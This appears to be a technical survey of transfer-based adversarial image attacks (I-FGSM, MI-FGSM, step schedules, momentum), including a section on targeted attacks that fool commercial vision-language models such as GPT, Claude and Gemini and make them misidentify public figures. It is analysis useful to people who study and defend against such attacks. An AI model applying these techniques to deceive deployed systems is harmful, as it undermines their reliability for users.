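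*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) repeats the conclusion that researchers had overestimated the difficulty of targeted transfer by allowing too few iterations. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) also says that targeted attacks need many more iterations than untargeted ones, and *Two Heads Are Better Than One* gives this as a reason to fine-tune adversarial examples. *Logit Margin Matters* adopted the setting of 300 iterations, as did Wang and colleagues for targeted attacks in their 2026 benchmark.

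Zhao and colleagues chose 300 steps to ensure convergence, but their main results don't show that every attack had converged by then. When transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the logit attack gained 9.2 points between 100 and 300 steps, and they report no higher step count for it. The evidence that 300 steps improves on 20 is much stronger than the evidence that 300 is enough.

At one gradient evaluation per step, a 300-step attack takes 30 times as much compute as default MI-FGSM but less than one and a half times as much as ten-step VMI-FGSM. Compute is therefore not a good reason to rule out long targeted runs in a paper that allows VMI-FGSM.

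### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. It has no fixed list of classes, so researchers usually define the target as another image or a phrase. As surrogates, they use image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The attack moves the altered image's embedding closer to the target's, and researchers measure progress by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings.

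The logit loss has no direct counterpart here. The gradient of cosine similarity also shrinks near the maximum, though more slowly than that of cross-entropy. For embeddings of length 1, its size is the sine of the angle between them, which is 0.14 at a similarity of 0.99. The cross-entropy derivative is 0.01 in size at a probability of 0.99.

In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) varied the number of iterations from 100 to 500 and kept their other settings fixed, including a budget of 16/255 and a step size of 1/255. At that step size, a ten-step attack could move each pixel by at most 10 of the 16 levels the budget allowed. They attacked six commercial models, two each from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families.

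For each of 100 pairs of original and target images, the victim model described the altered image and the target image. A separate language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. This criterion is looser than requiring a classifier to output one exact class out of a thousand.

| Iterations | Mean success over six models | Successes out of 600 |
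|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.5% | 417 |
| 300 | 85.5% | 513 |
| 400 | 82.5% | 495 |
| 500 | 84.5% | 507 |

All six models became easier to fool as iterations increased from 100 to 300. At 400, success was lower than at 300 on every model. At 500, it was higher than at 300 on two models, unchanged on one and lower on three. Jia and colleagues kept 300 as their default because it had the highest mean success and took less computation than the longer runs.

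Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used far longer runs against the same kind of victim in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, with 15,000 steps in their main experiments. To study the step count, they altered a photograph of each of ten public figures to resemble each of the other nine, which gave 90 images. The attack succeeded if a model named the intended person.

Success rose most over the first 10,000 steps. It kept rising throughout on Llama 4 Maverick, but on Gemini 3.1 Pro it peaked at 10,000 steps and then declined slightly. Going from 15,000 to 20,000 steps added at most two or three points on any of the four models.

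The 10,000 steps in the longer runs can't be compared directly with the 300 that Jia and colleagues used, because the attacks differed in other ways. The longer runs had half the perturbation budget, at 8/255, and the victim model had to name a particular person. They also used different surrogates and a different loss function. Neither study tested the untargeted default of ten steps, so how much it would reduce attack success on these models remains unmeasured.

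### Whether one to three points mean anything

With 100 image pairs, each image accounts for one percentage point of a model's success rate. At a success rate near 85%, the standard error is about 3.6 points, so chance could easily produce a change of one to three points on a single model.

The mean over six models is less noisy, but it is unclear by how much. Its standard error would be about 1.5 points if all 600 outcomes were independent. They probably are not, because the six models appear to have been tested on the same altered images, and an image that conveys its target poorly can fail on several models at once. For the same reason, the fall on all six models at 400 iterations is weaker evidence than the same result from six separate experiments would be.

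Success rates in the paper by Jia and colleagues also depend on the choice of pairs. With the same six victims and 300 iterations, their attack succeeded 85.5% of the time on 100 pairs and 75.0% on 1,000 pairs. Two rival attacks also scored about ten points higher on the 100 pairs (69.0% against 58.9%, and 63.8% against 53.7%). The smaller set was therefore probably easier for every attack, so the success rates in the iteration curve should not be taken as general.

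The differences between attacks barely changed, however. The new attack beat its rivals by 16.5 and 21.7 points on the small set and by 16.1 and 21.3 on the large one. Comparisons on shared pairs can evidently be more precise than the separate success rates suggest, because an easy set raises the success rates of both attacks. The three-point dip at 400 iterations is therefore harder to dismiss as chance, although two comparisons between attacks are weak evidence of how much an iteration curve varies.

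Increasing the iterations from 100 to 300 adds 96 successes, and the rise appears on every model, so it is very unlikely to be noise. The one-point difference between 300 and 500 iterations is six outcomes out of 600, which gives no reason to prefer either. There are 18 fewer successes at 400 iterations than at 300, but the count rises by 12 at 500. If longer runs steadily damaged transfer, success should have fallen further at 500. Repeating the attack with new random draws would show whether the dip at 400 comes from the number of iterations or from chance in a single run.

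The decline on Gemini 3.1 Pro also warrants caution. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues suggest that long optimisation on the surrogates can reduce transfer to some victims, which is plausible. But in their main 15,000-step test, Gemini named the intended person for only 22.2% of the 90 images, and the standard error of that rate is about 4.4 percentage points. A different result on two or three images could account for a slight decline.

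## Step size and step schedules

The long targeted runs take fixed steps of one or two grey levels and rely on clipping to stay within the budget. Untargeted attacks usually set the step size α to ε/T, where ε is the budget and T is the number of iterations, so their steps add up to exactly the budget. This rule leaves most pixels well short of the budget, and any experiment that varies T also varies α.

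### What the rule does to one pixel

Suppose the sign of the gradient moves a pixel up $u$ times and down $d$ times in a run of $T = u + d$ steps. Under the rule, its total change is

$$\delta = \alpha (u - d) = \epsilon \, \frac{u - d}{T}$$

With ε = 16 and ten steps of 1.6 levels each, a pixel ends 12.8 levels from its original value if one step goes in the opposite direction to the rest, and 6.4 levels away if three do, regardless of when those steps occur.

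With larger steps, the order of upward and downward steps matters, because clipping cancels any movement beyond the edge. For example, if α = 3.2 and a pixel takes seven steps up and then three down, it reaches the edge at 16 after five steps, clipping cancels the next two, and the three downward steps bring it back to 6.4. If the downward steps come first, the pixel falls to −9.6 and then climbs 22.4 levels to 12.8 without touching the edge.

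| Step size α | Seven up, then three down | Three down, then seven up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 3.2 | 6.4 | 12.8 |
| 16 | −16 | 16 |

Clipping gives late gradients more influence than early ones. With steps of 16, any two consecutive steps in the same direction take a pixel to the edge of its range in that direction, so its final value depends only on the end of the run. A pixel can therefore finish at the bottom of its range even if seven of its ten steps were upward.

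In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues measured how much of the budget attacks use under the rule. They ran MI-FGSM and four related attacks on 1,000 images with ε = 16 and T = 10, and all five changed each pixel by a mean of between 10 and 11 levels. By the formula above, an average of fewer than two of the ten steps moved a pixel against its main direction.

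The shortfall could occur because pixels stop moving early or because they move back and forth. Zhu and colleagues found that more than 95% of pixels kept changing throughout MI-FGSM and one other attack, which rules out early stopping. More than half of the signs were still flipping at the end of the run. Flips must have been less common earlier, because if half of all pixels had flipped between every pair of consecutive steps, the mean change could not have exceeded about 8.8 levels.

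FGSM, by contrast, moves almost every pixel by the full 16 levels. So two attacks with the same budget can differ by a third or more in how much they change the image, and some of FGSM's advantage over I-FGSM may come from this difference.

### Separating α from T

When the step size α is set to ε/T with ε = 16, α is 16 at one step, 3.2 at five, 1.6 at ten and 0.8 at twenty. Because α shrinks as T grows, I-FGSM could transfer worse at higher T because of the extra gradients, the shorter steps, or the movement lost to sign flips.

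In *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran I-FGSM on ResNet-18 with one to five steps. With two or more steps, it fooled the surrogate every time, but with four or more, it transferred worse than FGSM. They reasoned that the steps differ only in direction, so directions computed near the original image must transfer better. The steps within one run do differ only in direction, but step length also fell from 16 levels in the one-step run to 3.2 in the five-step run, so the experiment did not separate the effects of direction and length.

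Three runs are enough to start separating the effects of the number of steps T and the step size α: five steps of 3.2, ten steps of 1.6 and ten steps of 3.2. The first and third differ only in T, and the second and third only in α. But the third run has twice the total step length of the others, so clipping affects only that run.

Two groups have written the relationship in a more general form. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network*, multiply the usual step by an amplification factor β, so α = βε/T. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework*, use two numbers, η and σ, with α = ε/η and T = ση. Solving for β and σ gives the same quantity in both cases:

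$$\beta = \sigma = \frac{\alpha T}{\epsilon}$$

This ratio is the total length of the steps as a multiple of the budget. It equals 1 under the usual rule, and it puts the recipes in this literature on one scale:

| Recipe, with ε = 16 | α | T | αT/ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Untargeted default | 1.6 | 10 | 1 |
| Original I-FGSM (Kurakin and colleagues) | 1 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Long untargeted run (Xie and colleagues) | 1.6 | 50 | 5 |
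| Vision-language attack (Jia and colleagues) | 1 | 300 | 18.75 |
| Targeted benchmark (Wang and colleagues) | 1.6 | 300 | 30 |
| Targeted logit attack (Zhao and colleagues) | 2 | 300 | 37.5 |

FGSM and the untargeted default both have a ratio of 1 but transfer very differently, so the ratio alone does not describe an attack. It does show that the original iterative attack already allowed slightly more movement than the budget, and that movement and budget were matched exactly only later.

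### Evidence for larger steps

Gao and colleagues noted that one large step often transfers better than many small ones, and looked for a compromise. They raised β while keeping several iterations, and the attacks fooled unseen models more often. They suggest that large steps help the attack avoid poor local optima, points where the surrogate's loss is higher than nearby but lower than elsewhere. They also point out that larger steps increase the size of the final perturbation at each pixel. If that second reason accounts for most of the gain, larger steps help mainly because they use more of the perturbation budget than the usual rule does.

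Larger steps also push more pixels past the perturbation budget, and clipping discards the excess. Gao and colleagues illustrate the effect with a linear function, whose output rises in proportion to the length of a step along its weights. Clipping shortens the step, so the output rises by less than the attacker intended. Their attack, PI-FGSM, reuses the discarded part. It keeps a running total of each pixel's unclipped movement and computes how far the total exceeds the budget. For each pixel, it then averages the excess of the surrounding pixels, excluding the pixel itself, and moves the pixel a further fixed amount in the direction of that average. Clipping still enforces the budget at the end of each step.

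With β = 1, each step is ε/T and the total perturbation never exceeds the budget, so there is no excess to redistribute and PI-FGSM becomes I-FGSM. PI-FGSM differs from I-FGSM only when the steps are larger. Its reported gains over earlier attacks, 9.2% on defended models and 3.7% on normally trained ones, therefore combine the effects of larger steps and of spreading the excess.

PI-FGSM's results were more mixed in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it beat MI-FGSM on nine of twelve victims, although it uses no momentum. It succeeded 57.9% of the time on Inception v3, compared with 37.4% for MI-FGSM, and 38.3% of the time against the DiffPure defence, compared with 13.3%. But it did worse on three of the four vision transformers, including Swin, where it succeeded 20.6% of the time, compared with 28.1% for MI-FGSM. The benchmark also includes GI-FGSM,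 which takes large steps only while building up its starting momentum.

For targeted attacks, *Patch-wise++ Perturbation for Adversarial Targeted Attacks* (2020) reports that amplified steps raised success by a large margin on every unseen model tested, with β = 4 as one suitable value. It also warns that a large step can carry the image out of the region that models assign to the target class. This risk matters less in untargeted attacks, which don't need to reach one particular class. Single-step targeted attacks, which take the largest step possible, were much less effective than iterative ones.

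Xie and colleagues combined a large constant step with more iterations, and they report that this improved the success rate of MI-FGSM with random resizing and gradient smoothing. To show what clipping removes, they ran this attack for 50 iterations with α = 1.6. Clipping first removed part of the perturbation at the eleventh iteration, the earliest at which the steps could add up to more than the perturbation limit. The removed part then grew and gradually settled into a fixed pattern, which they interpret as a balance between the gradient, which raises the loss, and clipping, which lowers it. They argue that, up to some number of iterations, the attack gains more from continuing than it loses to clipping.

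Their highest result, an average success rate of 96.2% on defended models, comes from a version that also sets random pixels to zero, at several rates, before computing gradients, so it should not be credited to the step size.

In *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, Zhang and colleagues varied only the step size, between 0.8 and 1.2 times ε/T. Larger steps improved transfer for several momentum attacks but sometimes reduced it, most clearly for PI-FGSM. They attribute this to large steps jumping over good solutions as well as poor ones. PI-FGSM already amplifies its steps, so it may have had less room for a further increase. When they tuned it for Google's Vision API, they reduced its step-size factor to 0.8.

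At a factor of 0.8 in this test, ten ordinary steps add up to 12.8 levels, so an attack such as MI-FGSM cannot use the whole budget of 16. Factors below 1.0 therefore reduce the usable budget as well as the step size, and some improvement between 0.8 and 1.0 is to be expected. The largest factor tested is 1.2, far below the value of 4 in the targeted experiments, so the test cannot show where larger steps stop helping for most attacks.

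### Schedules that take large steps first

An attacker can also change the step size during the run. Zhang and colleagues tested schedules in which step $i$ has length $\epsilon \hat{\alpha}_i$ and the shares $\hat{\alpha}_i$ add up to 1, so that the steps together still equal the budget. They defined four schedules:

$$\text{logarithmic: } \hat{\alpha}_i = \frac{\ln(T-i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} \ln(T-k)} \qquad \text{linear: } \hat{\alpha}_i = \frac{T-i}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} (T-k)}$$

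$$\text{exponential: } \hat{\alpha}_i = \frac{e^{T-i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} e^{T-k}} \qquad \text{power: } \hat{\alpha}_i = \frac{1/i^{p}}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} 1/k^{p}}$$

They set $p$ to 0.6. The logarithmic formula fails as printed because its last step requires the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. The same term appears in the sum in the denominator, so the formula is strictly undefined at every step. Numbering the steps from 0 to $T-1$ would fix this, but the last step would then have length zero. The linear formula as printed also gives the last step length zero, which wastes one gradient evaluation.

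With ε = 16, T = 10 and this repair to the logarithmic formula, the schedules give these step lengths in levels:

| Schedule | First step | Fifth step | Last step | Share of movement in first five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 50% |
| Power | 3.59 | 1.37 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Logarithmic | 2.44 | 1.90 | 0 | 68% |
| Linear | 3.20 | 1.78 | 0 | 78% |
| Exponential | 10.11 | 0.19 | 0.001 | 99% |

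In the exponential schedule, each step is about 37% as long as the one before. The last five steps together move a pixel by at most 0.11 levels, less than the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, so about five of the ten gradient evaluations have almost no effect on the image.

The first step of the exponential schedule covers 63% of the total movement, so the other nine together cannot reverse it. Except for pixels close to black or white, every pixel ends up on the same side of its original value as it would with FGSM. The later steps affect only how far it ends up from that value, between about 4.2 and 16 levels.

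All four schedules give early gradients more influence, whereas large constant steps with clipping favour late ones. Under the linear schedule, a pixel that moves up seven times and then down three times ends 13.9 levels above its original value. If the three downward steps come first, it ends 1.1 levels below. Both the schedules and large constant steps have improved transfer in some experiments, so favouring early gradients cannot fully explain the improvement.

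Zhang and colleagues tested the schedules on seven attacks with VGG-16 as the surrogate. Each cell shows the average success rate in per cent at ten steps, followed by the rate at the best setting they found.

| Attack | Constant | Logarithmic | Linear | Exponential | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.1 / 51.6 | 35.9 / 49.5 | 35.7 / 46.2 | 37.8 / 46.2 | 38.4 / 52.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 55.6 / 56.7 | 56.9 / 57.1 | 56.4 / 56.9 | 59.9 / 59.9 | 57.7 / 57.7 |
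| NI-FGSM | 57.4 / 58.6 | 58.6 / 59.1 | 60.4 / 60.7 | 57.9 / 57.9 | 58.3 / 59.0 |
| PI-FGSM | 60.2 / 61.0 | 60.8 / 61.2 | 61.2 / 62.0 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 56.1 / 56.2 |
| EMI-FGSM | 65.0 / 67.1 | 65.9 / 67.4 | 66.7 / 68.3 | 63.8 / 64.5 | 64.2 / 64.9 |
| VMI-FGSM | 69.5 / 73.8 | 73.9 / 74.1 | 70.3 / 70.9 | 71.1 / 71.1 | 69.7 / 70.5 |
| GIMI-FGSM | 60.7 / 61.7 | 61.1 / 61.9 | 60.9 / 60.9 | 58.8 / 59.0 | 61.8 / 62.5 |

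The paper concludes that scheduling improves all seven attacks, but this is true only if the attacker picks the right schedule for each one. Each of the four schedules is best for at least one attack. At ten steps, 21 of the 28 attack-schedule combinations beat the constant step and seven do worse. The largest loss is 8.1 points, for PI-FGSM with the exponential schedule.

Much of the benefit disappears when the constant-step attack is also tuned, with only 15 of the 28 combinations ahead of it. The logarithmic schedule raises VMI-FGSM by 4.4 points at ten steps but by only 0.3 at the best setting. It can still save computation, because it brings VMI-FGSM to 73.9% in ten steps, about the same as the constant step at its best setting, and constant-step VMI-FGSM was still improving at 20 iterations. MI-FGSM keeps the largest advantage after tuning, 3.2 points with the exponential schedule.

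The choice of surrogate also matters. Zhang and colleagues repeated five of the attacks with ResNet-18 as the surrogate. The table gives the change, in percentage points, from the constant step at T = 10, first with VGG-16 and then with ResNet-18.

| Attack | Logarithmic | Linear | Exponential | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | −0.2 / +1.5 | −0.4 / +2.4 | +1.7 / +1.5 | +2.3 / −0.9 |
| MI-FGSM | +1.3 / +0.6 | +0.8 / +1.3 | +4.3 / +0.8 | +2.1 / +0.1 |
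| PI-FGSM | +0.6 / +1.2 | +1.0 / +0.8 | −8.1 / +0.6 | −4.1 / −1.5 |
| VMI-FGSM | +4.4 / +2.4 | +0.8 / +1.6 | +1.6 / −1.4 | +0.2 / −0.9 |
| GIMI-FGSM | +0.4 / +1.7 | +0.2 / +0.8 | −1.9 / −1.3 | +1.1 / −0.3 |

In seven of these 20 combinations, the schedule helps on one surrogate and hurts on the other. The power schedule is the best one for I-FGSM on VGG-16 but the only one that hurts it on ResNet-18. The logarithmic and linear schedules are more dependable. Across both surrogates, each beats the constant step in 11 of 12 tests, all except I-FGSM on VGG-16. An attacker who cannot test schedules on other models would do best with one of these two, although many of the gains are only about a point.

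The earlier experiment by Zhang, Liu and colleagues also suggests that the exact shape of the step-size decrease matters little for plain I-FGSM. They tried logarithmic, linear, squared and exponential decreases on ResNet-18, and the average gains on unseen models were between 2.66 and 2.98 points. The results were still below those of FGSM. They attributed this to the tiny steps at the end of the run and turned to attacks that take more of their gradients near the original image.

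Schedules also help stronger attacks. Zhang and colleagues combined their methods in an attack on several surrogates, and removing the schedule lowered its success by 0.6 to 2.7 points on five defences. In a small test on models that classify events from sound and video, a schedule raised MI-FGSM's success from 39.5% to 42.1% on one victim and from 40.6% to 41.9% on another. With only 200 adversarial examples, chance could explain both increases.

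### Step sizes that respond to the gradient

A schedule gives every pixel the same step length at a given iteration. Several attacks instead set the length separately for each pixel. The gradient relevance attack, GRA, which Zhu and colleagues designed after measuring the sign flips, shortens a pixel's step each time the sign of its accumulated gradient changes. The step length is α times a factor $M_t$ that follows this rule:

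$$M_{t+1} = \begin{cases} M_t & \text{if the sign stays the same} \\ 0.94\, M_t & \text{if the sign changes} \end{cases}$$

The factor starts at 1/0.94. The accumulated gradient starts at zero, so the first step counts as a sign change and brings the factor to 1. After that the decay is mild. A pixel that flips at every later step still moves 0.92 levels at the tenth step, and one that moves up seven times and then down three times ends at 6.7 levels, compared with 6.4 without the decay.

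Zhu and colleagues reason that a pixel whose sign keeps flipping is probably close to its best value and that a fixed step keeps jumping past it. But the gradient comes from the surrogate, so the best value for fooling the surrogate may not be the best for fooling the victim. Zhu and colleagues chose a decay factor of 0.94 after testing values from 0.5 to 1.0 (no decay), because success was relatively high near 0.94 on both normally and adversarially trained models. GRA also averages gradients from 20 points around the image, so its overall results do not show how much the shorter steps contribute.

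Other attacks change or replace the sign function, which moves a pixel equally far whether its gradient is large or tiny. The staircase method, I-FGS²M, sorts the gradient entries into intervals by size and gives each interval its own step length. AI-FGTM borrows from Adam, a common optimiser for training neural networks. It divides the accumulated gradient by the square root of the accumulated squared gradients and passes the result through tanh, which is close to the sign for large values and nearly proportional to its input for small ones. Wang and colleagues' formula for AI-FGTM also includes a step-size schedule. With Adam's usual decay rates, 0.9 and 0.999, the length factor roughly doubles over ten steps, so the attack takes larger steps later.

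Long, Tao and colleagues, in *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks*, remove the sign altogether. Write $g_t$ for the gradient of the surrogate's loss at step $t$. Their attack, AdaMSI-FGM, updates the image by

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{ x_t + \alpha \frac{g_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \xi_t} + c_t (x_t - x_{t-1}) \right\}, \qquad v_t = \frac{1}{t} \sum_{j=1}^{t} g_j^2$$

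Here $\xi_t$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and $c_t$ is a momentum weight that the attack computes from the sizes of recent gradients. At the first step $v_1 = g_1^2$, so the fraction is the sign of the gradient. At later steps, its size depends on how the current gradient compares with that pixel's past gradients. If the past gradients were close to zero, the fraction can reach $\sqrt{t}$, or about 3.2 at the tenth step. If the current gradient is small relative to the past ones, the pixel barely changes.

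Long and colleagues argue against using the sign of the gradient because sign-based methods can fail to reach the optimum even in some convex problems, where every local optimum is also a global one. They prove that for convex functions their method's regret, its accumulated shortfall against the best fixed point, grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps. This guarantee has limited relevance for transfer attacks because a deep network's loss is not convex, ten steps are few for a result about long runs, and a better optimum on the surrogate may not transfer better.

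The AdaMSI-FGM experiments change the step size along with the update rule. They use a budget of 4/255 and ten iterations, with a step size α of 0.4/255 for the comparison attacks and 0.1/255 for AdaMSI-FGM. AdaMSI-FGM's first step is therefore a quarter as long, although its later steps can grow because the momentum term adds a multiple of the previous movement. Under these settings, it beat two attacks that lack momentum by 2 to 17.8 points on unseen models.

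Whether AdaMSI-FGM does better than MI-FGSM depends on the models. Long and colleagues used four surrogates and tested each on three other normally trained networks. AdaMSI-FGM did better in six of these twelve pairs, worse in five and the same in one. With Inception-ResNet v2 as the surrogate, it did worse on all three networks, by about 4 to 6 points. On three adversarially trained networks, it did better in all twelve comparisons, by 0.4 to 5.4 points.

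The benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares these attacks under the default settings. The last column gives the published average with the surrogate, ResNet-50, excluded.

| Attack | Treatment of the step | Published average (%) | Average without surrogate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | constant | 27.7 | 21.7 |
| FGSM | one full-budget step | 30.3 | 28.7 |
| I-FGS²M | length depends on gradient size | 31.4 | 25.7 |
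| VA-I-FGSM | larger steps, may leave the ε-ball | 32.3 | 26.7 |
| AI-FGTM | tanh with Adam scaling | 36.3 | 31.0 |
| MI-FGSM | constant | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| AdaMSI-FGM | scaled by past gradients, no sign | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| PI-FGSM | amplified, excess spread to neighbours | 44.7 | 40.2 |
| VMI-FGSM | constant | 52.7 | 48.8 |
| GRA | shorter after each sign flip | 67.9 | 65.4 |

The staircase method and VA-I-FGSM improve on I-FGSM, but both transfer less well to unseen models than a single FGSM step. AdaMSI-FGM leads MI-FGSM by less than two points, mostly because of gains of 5 to 7 points on MobileNet and VGG-16. The advantage on defended models reported in its own paper does not reappear in the benchmark, where it averages half a point behind MI-FGSM over five different defences from those in the paper.

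MI-FGSM is a closer comparison for AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM than VMI-FGSM is, because these two attacks compute one gradient per step and VMI-FGSM computes about 21. Wang and colleagues cite both as later attacks that fail to beat VMI-FGSM, and see this as a sign of unfair comparisons in the literature. GRA computes about as many gradients as VMI-FGSM and is almost 17 points ahead of it on unseen models. But GRA also combines those gradients differently and samples them from a wider area. Since its step length decays only mildly, these two changes probably account for most of its lead.

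## How much momentum to keep and where to start it

Default MI-FGSM takes ten steps of equal length, as I-FGSM does, so the two attacks differ only in step direction. In MI-FGSM, the direction depends on how much weight past gradients keep and on the momentum accumulated before the first step. The default momentum decay factor, μ = 1, works well in tests, but replacing the default of starting the momentum at zero with a better initial value increases transfer by several points.

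### The momentum update written out

At each step, MI-FGSM computes the surrogate's gradient at the current image, $d_t = \nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)$, and divides it by the sum of its absolute values, its L1 norm. It then multiplies the accumulated gradient $g_t$ by μ, adds the normalised gradient $\hat{g}_t$ and moves every pixel by the sign of the result:

$$\hat{g}_t = \frac{d_t}{\|d_t\|_1}, \qquad g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \hat{g}_t, \qquad x_{t+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})\right\}$$

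Dong and colleagues normalise the gradient because its size varies between iterations, and they note that any norm would work. The variation can be large because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss contains the factor $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the surrogate assigns to the correct class. This factor is 0.01 when the surrogate is 99% sure of the correct class, and 0.99 once the attack has pushed that probability down to 1%. If the gradients were otherwise equal in size, the later one would be 99 times as large as the first, and without normalisation the early gradients would contribute little to the momentum.

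With the first step numbered 0, substituting the update into itself gives a weighted sum of the normalised gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \sum_{k=0}^{t} \mu^{t-k}\, \hat{g}_k + \mu^{t+1} g_0$$

The last term disappears when the attack starts with zero momentum. Only the relative weights matter, because the attack uses only the sign of the sum. At the last step of a ten-step attack, they are:

| μ | Weight of first gradient relative to last | First gradient's share of total weight | Last gradient's share |
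|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 3% | 22% |
| 1.0 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1.2 | 5.2 | 20% | 4% |
| 2.0 | 512 | 50% | 0.1% |

At μ = 0 the attack is I-FGSM, and at μ = 1 every past gradient counts equally. Above 1, older gradients count for more than newer ones, so the name "decay factor" is misleading. At μ = 2 the first gradient outweighs all later ones combined, so a pixel whose gradients stay similar in size moves in the same direction in all ten iterations and ends where FGSM would put it. Raising μ from 0 to 2 therefore takes the attack from I-FGSM almost to FGSM.

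The effect on a single pixel depends on the order of its gradients. Suppose that seven of its ten normalised gradients point up and three point down, all equal in size, with ε = 16 and steps of 1.6. The pixel's final change, in grey levels, is:

| μ | Seven up, then three down | Three down, then seven up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.8 | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.0 | 16 | −1.6 |
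| 1.2 | 16 | −16 |

With μ = 0.5, momentum makes no difference in this example, because the accumulated gradient stays below twice the size of a new one and a single opposing gradient reverses it. With μ = 1.2, the first three gradients decide all ten steps. Real gradients vary in size and depend on the path the attack takes, so this example only illustrates how quickly the balance between old and new gradients shifts around μ = 1.

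### The best decay factor

The default of μ = 1 comes from a sweep by Dong's group on Inception v3. In *Bag of Tricks*, Zhang and colleagues repeated the sweep on VGG-16 with more attacks, testing μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2, and found that transfer was best at 1.0 or 1.2. Because results on two different surrogates support a value of about 1, μ is the best supported of the default settings.

That support covers only runs of about ten steps, because the gradients' relative weights depend on both μ and the iteration count T. At μ = 1.2, the first gradient counts about twice as much as the last in a five-step attack and 32 times as much in a twenty-step attack. By the thirtieth step, each new gradient has less than 0.1% of the total weight, compared with about 3.3% at μ = 1. A 300-step targeted attack at μ = 1.2 would therefore use most of its computation on gradients that barely affect its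 direction.

The settings that Zhang and colleagues chose for Google's Vision API partly fit this. They used a momentum factor of 1.2 for MI-FGSM with five steps, but 0.95 for PI-FGSM with 18 steps and 1.0 for VMI-FGSM with 32. It is less clear whether GIMI-FGSM fits, because they ran four steps after nine preliminary ones with a factor of 1.3, which gives the earliest gradient 23 times the weight of the last.

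Dong and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between successive perturbations on 1,000 images to see how momentum affects an attack's path. Cosine similarity is 1 when two perturbations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It was higher with momentum (MI-FGSM) than without it (I-FGSM), and they consider this steadier direction one reason that MI-FGSM transfers better.

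Some of that steadiness follows from the formula alone. Suppose that all gradients have the same length and that any two of them are at right angles, so they agree on nothing. With μ = 1, the sum of the first $i$ gradients and the sum of the first $j$, where $i < j$, then have a cosine similarity of

$$\frac{i}{\sqrt{i}\,\sqrt{j}} = \sqrt{\frac{i}{j}}$$

The similarity between the accumulated gradients after nine and ten steps is 0.95, even though the tenth gradient is unrelated to the other nine. A high similarity confirms that momentum smooths the path, but not that the smoother path leads to better adversarial examples. The evidence for that is the success rates.

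### Looking ahead before computing the gradient

MI-FGSM computes each gradient at the current image, although the accumulated gradient already indicates roughly where the image will go next. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, borrowed a method from convex optimisation that computes the gradient a little further along:

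$$x_t^{nes} = x_t^{adv} + \alpha \mu\, g_t, \qquad d_t = \nabla_x J(x_t^{nes}, y)$$

The attack, NI-FGSM, then normalises and accumulates this gradient and moves the actual image as MI-FGSM does. It still needs only one gradient evaluation per step. The gradient computed ahead is meant to correct the direction before the step if the accumulated gradient would carry the image past a good point. When momentum starts at zero, the look-ahead point is the image itself, so the first step is the same as in MI-FGSM.

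NI-FGSM usually transfers slightly better. The rates below are percentages averaged over unseen models. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested four surrogates in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization*, and their rows cover only the three unseen networks with normal training. The last row, from the 2026 benchmark, covers twelve victims, including defences.

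| Surrogate | Source | MI-FGSM | NI-FGSM | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Wang, Chen and colleagues | 40.2 | 48.2 | 8.0 |
| Inception v4 | Wang, Chen and colleagues | 48.1 | 53.4 | 5.3 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Wang, Chen and colleagues | 51.6 | 53.9 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-101 | Wang, Chen and colleagues | 53.5 | 59.9 | 6.4 |
| VGG-16 | Zhang and colleagues | 55.6 | 57.4 | 1.8 |
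| ResNet-18 | Zhang and colleagues | 62.1 | 63.7 | 1.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | Zhang and colleagues | 79.7 | 82.3 | 2.6 |
| ViT | Zhang and colleagues | 66.2 | 66.9 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Wang and colleagues | 33.1 | 35.0 | 1.9 |

With ResNet-34 as the surrogate, *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) reports gains of only 0.4 to 1.5 points on seven unseen models. On three adversarially trained networks, Wang, Chen and colleagues measured slightly lower average success for NI-FGSM than for MI-FGSM with every surrogate except Inception v3.

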